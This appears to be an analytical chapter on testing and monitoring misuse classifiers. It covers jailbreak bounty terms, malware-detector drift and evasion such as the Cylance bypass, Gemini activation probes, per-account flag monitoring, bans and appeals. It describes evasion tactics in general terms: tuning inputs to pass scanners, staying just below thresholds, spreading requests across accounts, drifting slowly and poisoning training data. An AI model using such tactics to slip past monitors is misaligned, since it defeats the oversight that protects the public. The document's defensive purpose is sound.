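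Anthropic's paid bounty for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers is much more restrictive than its cyber programme. Researchers have to apply, and Anthropic grades their findings with an internal rubric at its own discretion. They also sign an agreement not to disclose jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed them. OpenAI's bounty has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the cyber programme more open because of government pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than those for biological or chemical weapons.

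Secrecy is useful because a published jailbreak can help criminals until the company fixes it. But a secrecy agreement with no end date hides how long fixes take, and may prevent a researcher from warning a second company that the jailbreak also works on its model.

Researchers outside these programmes have less protection. Testing a model for harmful answers can violate its terms of use. The usual promises not to pursue good-faith researchers may not apply, because many companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI directs people to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

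Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies accept reports all year and limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected companies. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and pay researchers from a fund supported by the companies. The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though companies can choose not to respond.

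Fixed disclosure deadlines are riskier for jailbreaks that a company cannot fix quickly, a possibility that Anthropic's scale explicitly allows for. If a deadline passes before the fix is ready, even a general description could help a skilled attacker rediscover the method. The clearinghouse would need the power to extend the deadline in such cases, and would have to publish how often it did so to keep extensions from becoming another form of indefinite secrecy.

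## Malware detectors: why test scores fall after release

The right label for a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5 could change within months, as other companies released better models. Antivirus companies have had a similar problem for decades, because malware authors keep rewriting their programs. An unchanged detector that did well in tests can miss far more malware a year later.

Malware detectors perform worse after release because of drift, which is a change in the inputs, in what they indicate, or both. New kinds of malware change the inputs. What an input indicates changes when, for example, an Android function that first appeared mainly in malware becomes common in ordinary apps. A detector that learned to treat the function as suspicious will then flag harmless software.

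Some of the drop in scores would happen without any opponent, since operating systems change and programmers adopt new tools. The rest happens because malware authors deliberately evade detection. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit drafts to public scanners such as VirusTotal, which runs each file through about 70 antivirus products, and revise the drafts until no product detects them. Dalvi and colleagues distinguished this adaptation from drift, but a malware detector's falling score usually reflects both.

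### What a static detector reads

A static detector classifies a program without running it. Software first turns the file into a list of numbers, called features. One widely used set of features comes from EMBER, a series of public malware datasets. The latest version has 2,568 features for each Windows program, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, details of its digital signature, and whether it contains any of 76 telltale pieces of text. The classifier is often a set of decision trees, each of which tests a few features and contributes to the file's score. Other detectors, such as MalConv, are neural networks that read the raw bytes and learn their own features.

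These features describe what a file looks like, not what it does when it runs. A Windows program contains areas that the operating system ignores or hardly uses, and it can carry data that the program never reads. A malware author can therefore change many features without changing what the program does.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 Windows detectors. They measured ordinary performance by the F1 score, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of malware caught:

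F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

MalConv and a decision-tree classifier using EMBER features both scored 0.99 on an ordinary test. Ponte and colleagues then altered malware without breaking it, using searches of up to 500 queries. They measured the share each detector still caught as they permitted greater changes, and averaged the results. On this average, the decision trees scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18. The searches used only the detectors' outputs, so an attacker with a copy of the model might do better against both.

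In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found this kind of weakness in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product based on machine learning. They altered malicious programs and tested the product on them. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, it missed almost 90% of 384 altered programs, and all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019. The researchers called their technique a universal bypass. The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), confirmed the problem and announced a fix, but said the technique defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Both accounts could be true if other components would have stopped some of the programs.

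The vendor added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the particular alterations and make similar ones harder to find, but saw no easy solution to the general weakness. In a follow-up post, BlackBerry Cylance described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining.

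### Tests that train on the future

A company that retrains its detector periodically needs to know how fast the detector's performance declines, and many published tests cannot show that. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two well-known Android detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Drebin adds up weighted features of an app, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app's functions call one another. The table gives F1 scores for four ways of dividing the same apps into training and test sets.

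| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test includes malware older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless apps and malware come from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All training apps older than all test apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split is likely to put members of each family in both the training set and the test set. The detector then has to recognise relatives of programs it has already seen. In real use, it also has to recognise the first members of new families, before it has seen any of their relatives.

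The third row has a different fault. If the malware in a collection is older than the harmless apps, a detector can do well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. A recently introduced Android function in an app would then be strong evidence that the app was harmless, but only because of how the collection was assembled.

Pendlebury and colleagues also showed that scores are inflated when a test set contains too much malware. They trained Drebin and MaMaDroid on earlier apps, 90% of them malware, and tested them on later apps. With a realistic 10% malware in the test set, Drebin's F1 was 0.45 and MaMaDroid's was 0.30. When they removed harmless apps until malware made up 90% of the test set, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96.

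Precision and F1 both rise when harmful inputs are more common. A detector that catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.71 if 10% of the apps are malicious and 0.89 if 90% are. The MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file is older than every test file.
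- Within each test period, harmless and malicious files come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in real use.

The last rule depends on an estimate of how many Android apps are malware. Sources range from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%. The rule does not cover the training set, where a developer can choose whatever share works best. Raising the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50% reduced the number of malicious apps it missed over two years from 5,689 to 2,689, but increased its false positives from 274 to 4,160.

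Eight years after *TESSERACT* first appeared, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that these two biases, in time and class ratio, invalidate a large fraction of published detection results.

### One score for several years

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test period into N equal slots, usually months, and compute a score f for each. They then calculate the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT, for "area under time":

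AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here xₖ is the k-th time slot. The formula averages the scores in each pair of neighbouring slots and then averages the results, so a perfect detector has an AUT of 1. If a detector's F1 is 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months, the pairs average 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, and the AUT is 0.60.

Over 24 months without retraining, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A neural network that used Drebin's features did worse than Drebin in the first few months but reached 0.64 over the whole period, which suggested that deep learning might age better. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the original study, extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and 48 months of testing. Drebin scored 0.50 and the neural network 0.49, so they withdrew the suggestion.

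A single AUT also doesn't show when a detector fails. In the longer test, Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months and 0.31 two years later. It rose to 0.55 near the end, then fell to 0.14 in the last quarter. The AUT over all four years was 0.50, and an operator who planned around that figure would be badly wrong in several of those periods.

Ponte and colleagues also object that AUT gives a month with few files the same weight as a busy one. They instead weight each period's F1 by its number of files. This stops noisy scores from months with few files from distorting the result, but a busy early period can then hide a sharp fall later. Reporting each period's F1 as well avoids both problems.

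### How fast detectors age

In *EXE-Bench*, the decision trees and MalConv both scored 0.99 on files from the same collection as their training data, which dated from 2017 or earlier. On files from January 2019 to April 2022, the decision trees averaged 0.78 and MalConv 0.52. Ageing may not explain the whole fall, because the later files came from a different collection. Ponte and colleagues also had to date these files by a timestamp inside each program, which the program's author can forge. They discarded impossible dates, but this check would miss plausible false ones.

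*AsmRAG* (2026) reports a slower decline. The F1 score of a classifier based on EMBER features fell steadily across four successive groups of files, from 0.948 for mid-2023 to 0.905 for the second half of 2024. Kan and colleagues likewise found much less drift in Windows programs and PDF documents than in Android apps. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, though their PDF test lasted only ten weeks.

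Time since training does not by itself predict the loss well. *McNdroid* (2026) trained Android detectors on apps from 2013 and found large losses on later apps, but the most distant years were not always the worst. A detector's performance can partly recover if old techniques return or a later year contains familiar malware families, so one good month is weak evidence that it has stopped declining.

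### EMBER2024 and the files that every product missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset organized by date from the start. It contains more than 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. A decision-tree classifier caught 94.5% of the test malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

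Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features withstand several weeks of drift. That seems right, but 12 weeks is too short to reveal a decline like the one in *AsmRAG*. The test set also breaks the rule about realistic class ratios, because half of the files in each week are malicious. This would inflate precision, but it doesn't affect the 94.5%, which is the share of malware detected at a fixed false positive rate.

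The dataset also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that five or more unrelated products detected when the files were scanned again at least 30 days later. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the 303,000 harmless files in the test set and got an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.57. This measure summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

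The score on the ordinary test set was above 0.99, but it can't be compared fairly with the challenge score because precision depends on how much of the set is malware. A better comparison is a test that mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 malware files from 75 families absent from the training data. The score on that test was 0.90. Only 0.9% of its files were malware, compared with 2% in the challenge test, which should have made a high score harder to reach. The challenge set had a different mix of file types, but its score on Windows programs alone was still only about 0.63.

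Files that had escaped every antivirus product were much harder for the classifier than files from new families. They came from all 64 weeks, including the 52 that supplied the training data, so age cannot be the main reason they were harder. A test in time order can measure the effect of age and still miss this weakness unless the tester deliberately collects evasive files.

### Labels that arrive late

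The challenge set also shows the problem with labelling files too early. Going by antivirus verdicts from the day they appeared, all 6,315 files would have been labelled harmless, and a detector that passed them would have been credited with a correct decision on every one. Joyce and colleagues avoided this by collecting the verdicts again at least 90 days after each file first appeared, and they discarded files whose status was still unclear. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier research that found antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

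Labels that arrive late can make a failing detector seem accurate. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 files a month, of which 2,000 are malicious. In January it catches 1,900 of the malicious files, so its false negative rate is 5%. By June a new malware family makes up 800 of the 2,000, and the detector catches only 100 of those.

| Malicious files in June | Total | Caught | Missed | Labelled malicious by 30 June |
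|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families | 1,200 | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |
| New family | 800 | 100 | 700 | 100 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,240 | 760 | 1,300 |

The only labelled files from the new family are the 100 that the detector flagged, because staff examined those. On the labels available at the end of June, the detector missed 60 of 1,300 malicious files, or 4.6%, slightly better than in January. The true miss rate is 38%, because the detector also missed 700 files from the new family, which count as correct decisions until antivirus products detect them months later.

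The number of correct flags falls from 1,900 to 1,240, but an operator could easily mistake this for a month with fewer attacks. The gap would show up sooner if people labelled a random sample of the files the detector had passed.

### What scheduled retraining costs

The usual response to drift is to label recent files at regular intervals and retrain the detector. Labelling takes a lot of work, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. A common way to reduce this work, called active learning, is to label only the files the detector is least certain about.

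Kan and colleagues compared these policies over 48 months of Android apps. The rejection policy in the last row sets aside unfamiliar files instead of classifying them.

| Policy | Apps labelled | Apps set aside | AUT, Drebin | AUT, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
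| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection, no retraining | 0 | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (network) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The first labels help far more than later ones. Labelling 1% of the apps takes about 42 labels a month, roughly half a day's work at 80 a day, and raises Drebin's AUT by 0.14. Raising the share from 25% to 100% takes another 151,000 labels in total and adds only 0.03. Labelling every app would take more than 52 working days for each month of apps, so few companies could do it by hand.

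These gains may be smaller in practice. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their original collection in 2016 so that the antivirus verdicts would have time to settle, but an operator who retrains every month has no settled verdicts for last month's files. The operator must either pay people to label them or accept labels that mark some new malware as harmless, which would train the detector to miss it.

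Retraining also has to preserve what the detector learned from earlier data. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes MADAR, a method that reduces the resources needed by retraining on a mix of typical and unusual examples from earlier data instead of on all the data.

### Retraining on an alarm

Retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort in months when little changes. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only after a drift alarm. The 400 experiments covered four types of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. Classifiers retrained after alarms were much more accurate than those never retrained. They were only slightly less accurate than those retrained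 at regular intervals, and needed far fewer rounds of training.

An alarm based on the detector's accuracy would be the most reliable, but measuring accuracy requires labels, which arrive late. Berruz Chungata and colleagues therefore monitored the files themselves. Their best method learns what most files in a batch look like, then counts how many later files don't fit that pattern. If the ratio of these outliers to ordinary files changes enough, the method raises an alarm and the classifier is retrained.

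Such an alarm can go off needlessly, since a popular new programming tool could change thousands of harmless files without making the detector less accurate. It can also miss changes that matter. In the June example, the new family made up 800 of 100,000 files. If 5,000 files normally counted as outliers, the new family would raise that to about 5,800 even if all its files looked unusual. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that increase might go off often in ordinary months. Gradual change is also harder to detect than a sudden jump, which helps an attacker who alters his files a little at a time.

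An alarm reduces computing more than labeling, because once it goes off, someone still has to find out which of the new files are malicious.

### Declining to classify unfamiliar files

A detector can also withhold a verdict on a file that looks unlike the examples it was trained on. Transcend and its successor Transcendent compare each file with earlier examples that have the label the detector predicts for it. If the file fits that group poorly, the system quarantines it for a person to check. Another method, CADE, also tries to explain what makes the file unfamiliar.

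In Kan and colleagues' four-year test, rejection on its own did worse than labelling 1% of the apps, and with Drebin, it set aside about one app in seven. But over the first 24 months, it raised the neural network's AUT from 0.64 to 0.78, slightly more than labelling 25% of the apps did. The benefit faded later, perhaps because the rejection rule became outdated along with the detector. In the 2018 tests, rejection lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. People also still have to examine the rejected files, and if that takes a week, users either wait or run the files unchecked.

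Rejection and labelling work better together. When a person examines a quarantined file, they produce a label that the operator can use in the next round of training. *DRMD* (2025) trains one system to decide whether to classify a file, reject it or ask for a label. These methods still miss a malicious file if it resembles harmless ones so closely that the detector classifies it as harmless with high confidence.

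### Training on files that attackers supply

Anyone can submit files to a public scanner, including people who write malware, and many detectors learn from the files these scanners collect. An attacker could poison that data by submitting harmless-looking programs related to malware they plan to release, hoping that the next version of the detector learns to classify that malware as harmless. They could also submit many borderline files to use up an operator's labelling budget, since active learning selects such files for labelling. The experiments above did not include either attack, so we can't tell from their results how well each policy would work against them.

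Frequent automatic retraining gives such an attacker more chances and leaves staff less time to notice. Waiting for labels to settle reduces the risk but leaves the detector out of date for longer. An operator can limit how many training files come from any one source and test each new version against the old one on files whose labels people have checked. If the new version misses malware that the old one caught, the operator can keep using the old one while finding out why.

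## Live misuse monitoring: signals across requests and accounts

An antivirus company can eventually find out about malware it missed, because other products may detect the same files later. A company that offers a language model rarely finds out what its classifiers missed, because people who get harmful help won't report it and staff can read only a small fraction of the millions of daily requests. It therefore has to judge its classifiers by indirect signals, such as how many requests they flag and which accounts those requests come from.

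### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Test results are a poor guide to live performance if live requests look different from the test ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). They trained most of the probes without long inputs, set the thresholds on short prompts, and then tested the probes on inputs close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. To make a long attack, they placed a harmful request before, after or among the contents of several software projects.

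The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
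| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Selected probe (highest average over ten tokens) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The first probe fails on long attacks because averaging dilutes the evidence. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4 and each token of ordinary code scores −2. On its own, the request averages 4. Inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −1.9997, compared with −2 for the code alone.

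Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution but gives a long input many more chances to trigger a false flag. One probe that added up the highest scores from 20 learned scoring rules missed none of the long attacks and flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so one odd token has less influence.

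Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that performed about as well as the selected probe. Training one design from 100 random starting points and keeping the best result helped much less than changing the design.

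The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It missed only 2.4% of harmful prompts altered with published jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% of unaltered harmful prompts, perhaps because the alterations themselves looked suspicious.

Kramár and colleagues' results support the claim that probes came close to the language models' error rates at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also write in one passage that a probe outperformed every language model they tested, but their results don't support this. That probe had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weighting counts flagging an ordinary request ten times as heavily as missing an attack.

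Combining the probe with Flash did slightly better than using either alone, though the error bars are wide enough that this ranking could be wrong. The probe decided the cases with high or low scores and passed the roughly 8% in between to Flash. Google has since put probes into Gemini's public products. The paper reports the probes' results on test sets but not how many attacks they miss in use.

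### What the total number of flags can reveal

The flag rate is the easiest signal to collect in live use because it needs no labels. Suppose a service receives 2,000,000 requests a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic recorded in its shadow deployment. The classifier then averages 1,000 flags a day. If flags occur independently, the standard deviation is about √1,000, or 32, and the daily count falls between about 937 and 1,063 on 95% of days.

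Now one attacker triggers 50 extra flags. The total rises to about 1,050. Chance alone produces a total at least that high on about one ordinary day in 17, so nobody could detect the attacker from the total.

A rise to 1,400 flags would be far outside random variation, but its cause would still be unclear. Attacks could have increased, a university course could have started using the service for chemistry homework, or drift could have made the classifier flag more harmless requests. A fall is just as ambiguous, because attackers may have given up or found a way to evade the classifier.

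The total number of flags is better for detecting broken monitoring, especially if the company counts flags separately for each product and platform. On the platforms where Anthropic's contractors worked, the blocking classifiers were off for almost a year and there were no flags. A platform with heavy traffic and no flags deserves an immediate check, but the company will notice the missing flags only if that platform is on its list of platforms to monitor.

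### Scores just below the threshold, and classifiers that disagree

Scores contain more information than flags. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and on a normal day 4,000 requests score between 0.6 and 0.8. If that number rises to 6,000 while the number of flags stays at 1,000, the increase is too large to be chance, since random variation would typically move the count by only about 63. Attackers may be adjusting their requests until they score just below the threshold. A popular new use of the model could produce the same pattern, so staff have to read some of the 6,000 requests to find the cause.

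The distribution of scores won't reveal an attack that the classifier scores as entirely harmless. A successful jailbreak with a score of 0.01 would be hidden among nearly two million other low scores.

A second classifier can catch some of these cases if it makes different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, but three to four times as many attacks altered by published jailbreaks. When two such classifiers disagree on a request, it is a good candidate for human review because one of them must be wrong. When they agree, that doesn't prove they are right, since both may have missed the same attack.

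OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that uses several classifiers. Fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity in a way that needs closer inspection. If any of them flags it, a slower language model trained to apply OpenAI's safety policy determines whether to block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, another set of activation classifiers can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful, so a false alarm causes a short wait instead of a refusal.

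As in Anthropic's cascade, the slower model normally checks only the requests that the faster ones flag, so the company learns about a disagreement only when the slower model clears a flagged request. To find attacks that the faster models missed, the company could also send the slower model a random 0.1% of the remaining traffic, or about 2,000 requests a day in the example service.

### Flags per account

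The attacker who was invisible in the total is easy to find once the company counts flags by account. Suppose the 2,000,000 daily requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 200 each. An average account then has 0.1 flags a day, so an account with 50 stands out.

A company could therefore raise an alarm at a much lower number of flags. Under the same assumptions, about 1.5 accounts a day would reach three flags by chance, and about one account every 26 days would reach four.

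Counting by account also helps when each request looks acceptable. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful workflow spread over several sessions, accounts or products. It therefore reviews accounts for patterns such as repeated attempts to link software exploits together. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had beaten classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI but triggered many flags in the process. It advised companies to monitor for suspicious patterns across requests.

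The alarm's low false-positive rate depends on every harmless account having the same chance of being flagged, which is unrealistic. A security engineer might have 1% of her requests flagged, 20 times the average, because she asks about vulnerabilities all day. With 200 requests a day, she would average two flags and reach four on about one day in seven. If 100 of the 10,000 accounts were like hers, the alarm would pick out about 14 of them every day, many more than it would pick out by chance among ordinary users.

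Comparing each account with its own history would reduce these false alarms. But it would also help an attacker who raised his flag rate slowly, because his earlier attempts would become part of the baseline.

### Several accounts, shared accounts and bursts

An attacker can avoid the alarm by spreading his requests across accounts. If he triggers one flag on each of 50 accounts, he adds 50 to the roughly 950 accounts that have at least one flag on an ordinary day. The company has to recognise that the same person is using those 50.

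Shared tasks can connect accounts even if no single request would justify a ban. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that wrote social media posts criticising the United States under invented identities. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms, and had it edit work reports that discussed their operational security. A more careful group would keep such reports out of ChatGPT.

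Bans don't necessarily end an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after an earlier disruption. According to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

Shared accounts cause the opposite problem, because many people appear as one. Suppose the maker of a homework app sends 100,000 requests a day through a single account, which averages 50 flags a day with a standard deviation of about 7. Fifty extra flags in a day would be obvious, but ten could be chance. Even with fifty, the model's developer would know only that someone using the app was responsible, and suspending the account would cut off every student. OpenAI lets business customers attach a safety identifier to each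 end user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person. The customer has to supply the identifiers, which are only as reliable as its checks on who its users are.

Bursts of related requests make both the daily total and the count for each account less reliable. The standard deviation of 32 holds only if flags are independent. If they instead arrive in groups of ten, perhaps because programs automatically resend blocked requests, the daily total consists of about 100 groups and its standard deviation rises to about 100, so 50 extra flags are even harder to see. A harmless program stuck in a loop could also put 50 flags on one account within a minute. Counting identical requests only once prevents this, but merging near-identical ones as well may hide an attacker who is trying small variations.

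### Reports from outside the company

Developers find some misuse only because of evidence from outside their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company's investigation of a Cambodian group began with a lead from WhatsApp. The group used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate police. A messaging company may hear from the victims, while the language model's developer sees only requests to write or translate friendly messages.

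Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise describes a two-part system of user reports and the company's own detection. Outside reports can reveal misuse that never triggered a flag, but they tend to come late, and they depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to a particular model.

No company sees all of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models for different stages of their work. An account that looks harmless at one company could belong to someone who gets the dangerous help from another. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing evidence, and OpenAI says it passed on signals from the scam investigation.

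Evidence from inside an account can also mislead. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers OpenAI's October 2026 report on a campaign aimed at Latin America. OpenAI found reports in which the operators described their successes, but could not confirm all of these claims. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. The same report covers an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles in real media outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts either operation involved.

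OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. The count includes only operations the company found, so outsiders can't tell from it what share the company misses. A rise in the count could mean that abuse increased or that detection improved.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

To count flags by account, a company has to keep records that link requests to a user. The records have to go back further if the attacker is patient. An account that triggers one flag a day looks almost normal on any single day, but after 30 days it has 30 flags, while an average account has three.

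A company could keep only the dates and numbers of flags for this purpose, which reveal much less than the conversations. But someone has to read at least some of the text to check whether the flags were correct. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, with limited access to user information, inside secure systems and under confidentiality rules. Users have no easy way to check these assurances.

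Stronger privacy can also weaken monitoring. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data. It says in Astra's system card that its monitor for misaligned behaviour, which detects when an AI agent exceeds its user's instructions, complies with that promise, so OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. The monitor also can't join requests into one sequence if they lack a lasting conversation identifier. It still checks those requests and can send alerts, but it can't automatically pause the conversation.

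### Wrongful bans and appeals

Appeals are one of the few public signs of how often account enforcement goes wrong. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans that cites Anthropic's data.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
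|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, which the table omits, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals.

Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold between the last two periods in the table, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether successful appeals rose faster because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of accounts. The ban totals also include bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, so 11.4 million is not a count of dangerous users.

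The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of all bans in the period. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because someone who opens hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal each ban. But 0.37% is probably too low, because some people who lose an account unfairly don't appeal.

No AI Lockout says ordinary users can only submit a form and then hear nothing, while a public post can sometimes force a company to look again. It calls for each appeal to receive a real review and a reason. A low success rate for appeals could result from accurate bans or from careless reviews, so it doesn't settle this dispute. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says its staff can investigate a ban further after an appeal, and that banned users can still log in to export their data.

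OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work, so it has several options short of a ban. It can monitor an account more closely, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or make the model refuse more of its requests. It can also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which gives verified security researchers and defenders more freedom. For the engineer with two flags a day, any of these would be better than losing her account. Trusted access would probably suit her best, but she would have to prove her identity to get it.

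Appeals can reveal harmless users whom the company banned, but not attackers who got through, since they have nothing to appeal. Most false positives on single requests also go unappealed, because a user whose question is blocked may reword it or go elsewhere.

### From a confirmed miss to a fix

Suppose an outside report leads staff to a conversation in which the model gave harmful help and no classifier intervened. A sensible response has five steps:

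1. Reproduce the exchange and find out which part of the system failed.
2. Search stored traffic for similar requests from other accounts.
3. Limit the damage quickly, for example by restricting the accounts or lowering a threshold.
4. Retrain or repair the part that failed, then test it on new variations of the attack and on harmless requests that resemble it.
5. Add the attack to a regression test, a fixed set of past failures that every later version has to pass.

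The first step matters because the classifier may not be at fault. In Anthropic's first bounty, a programming error let text through after the classifier had correctly flagged it. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed that error. A company that kept no record of the conversation may be unable to reproduce the failure.

OpenAI follows parts of this process for Astra. It asks outside testers to submit complete attack conversations so that staff can reproduce and fix them. It judges severity first by how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak permits, and then by how much it reduces the model's ability. For cybersecurity, testers run a small part of ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing software exploits, before running all of it.

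Before release, OpenAI re-ran known jailbreaks and found no material regressions. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. It added defences against these and says it is still testing the defences against new and adapted attacks. A regression test is static, so passing it shows that known jailbreaks are still blocked but gives little evidence about new ones.

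OpenAI may also have to make the same repair more than once. Activation patterns differ between models, so it trains and tunes activation classifiers separately for each one. If a miss on Astra leads to a better activation classifier, the company still has to check whether its other models have the same weakness and retrain their classifiers too.

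## A test and monitoring plan worked through with numbers

An invented company runs a language assistant that receives 2,000,000 requests a day. It wants its classifier to stop requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. This section follows the whole process, from before the classifier's release to fixing a confirmed miss. The figures for the company, its attackers, its tests and its staff are invented. Figures from real studies appear with the study's name.

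### The threat model

The company writes the threat model first, because the test budgets depend on it.

| Part | Invented threat model |
|---|---|
| Goal | Detailed help with making a chemical or biological weapon |
| Knowledge | The classifier's general design and the list of forbidden topics, but not its parameters or thresholds |
| Access | Sends text and sees an answer or a refusal, never a score |
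| Budget | 20 accounts and 40 hours of work |

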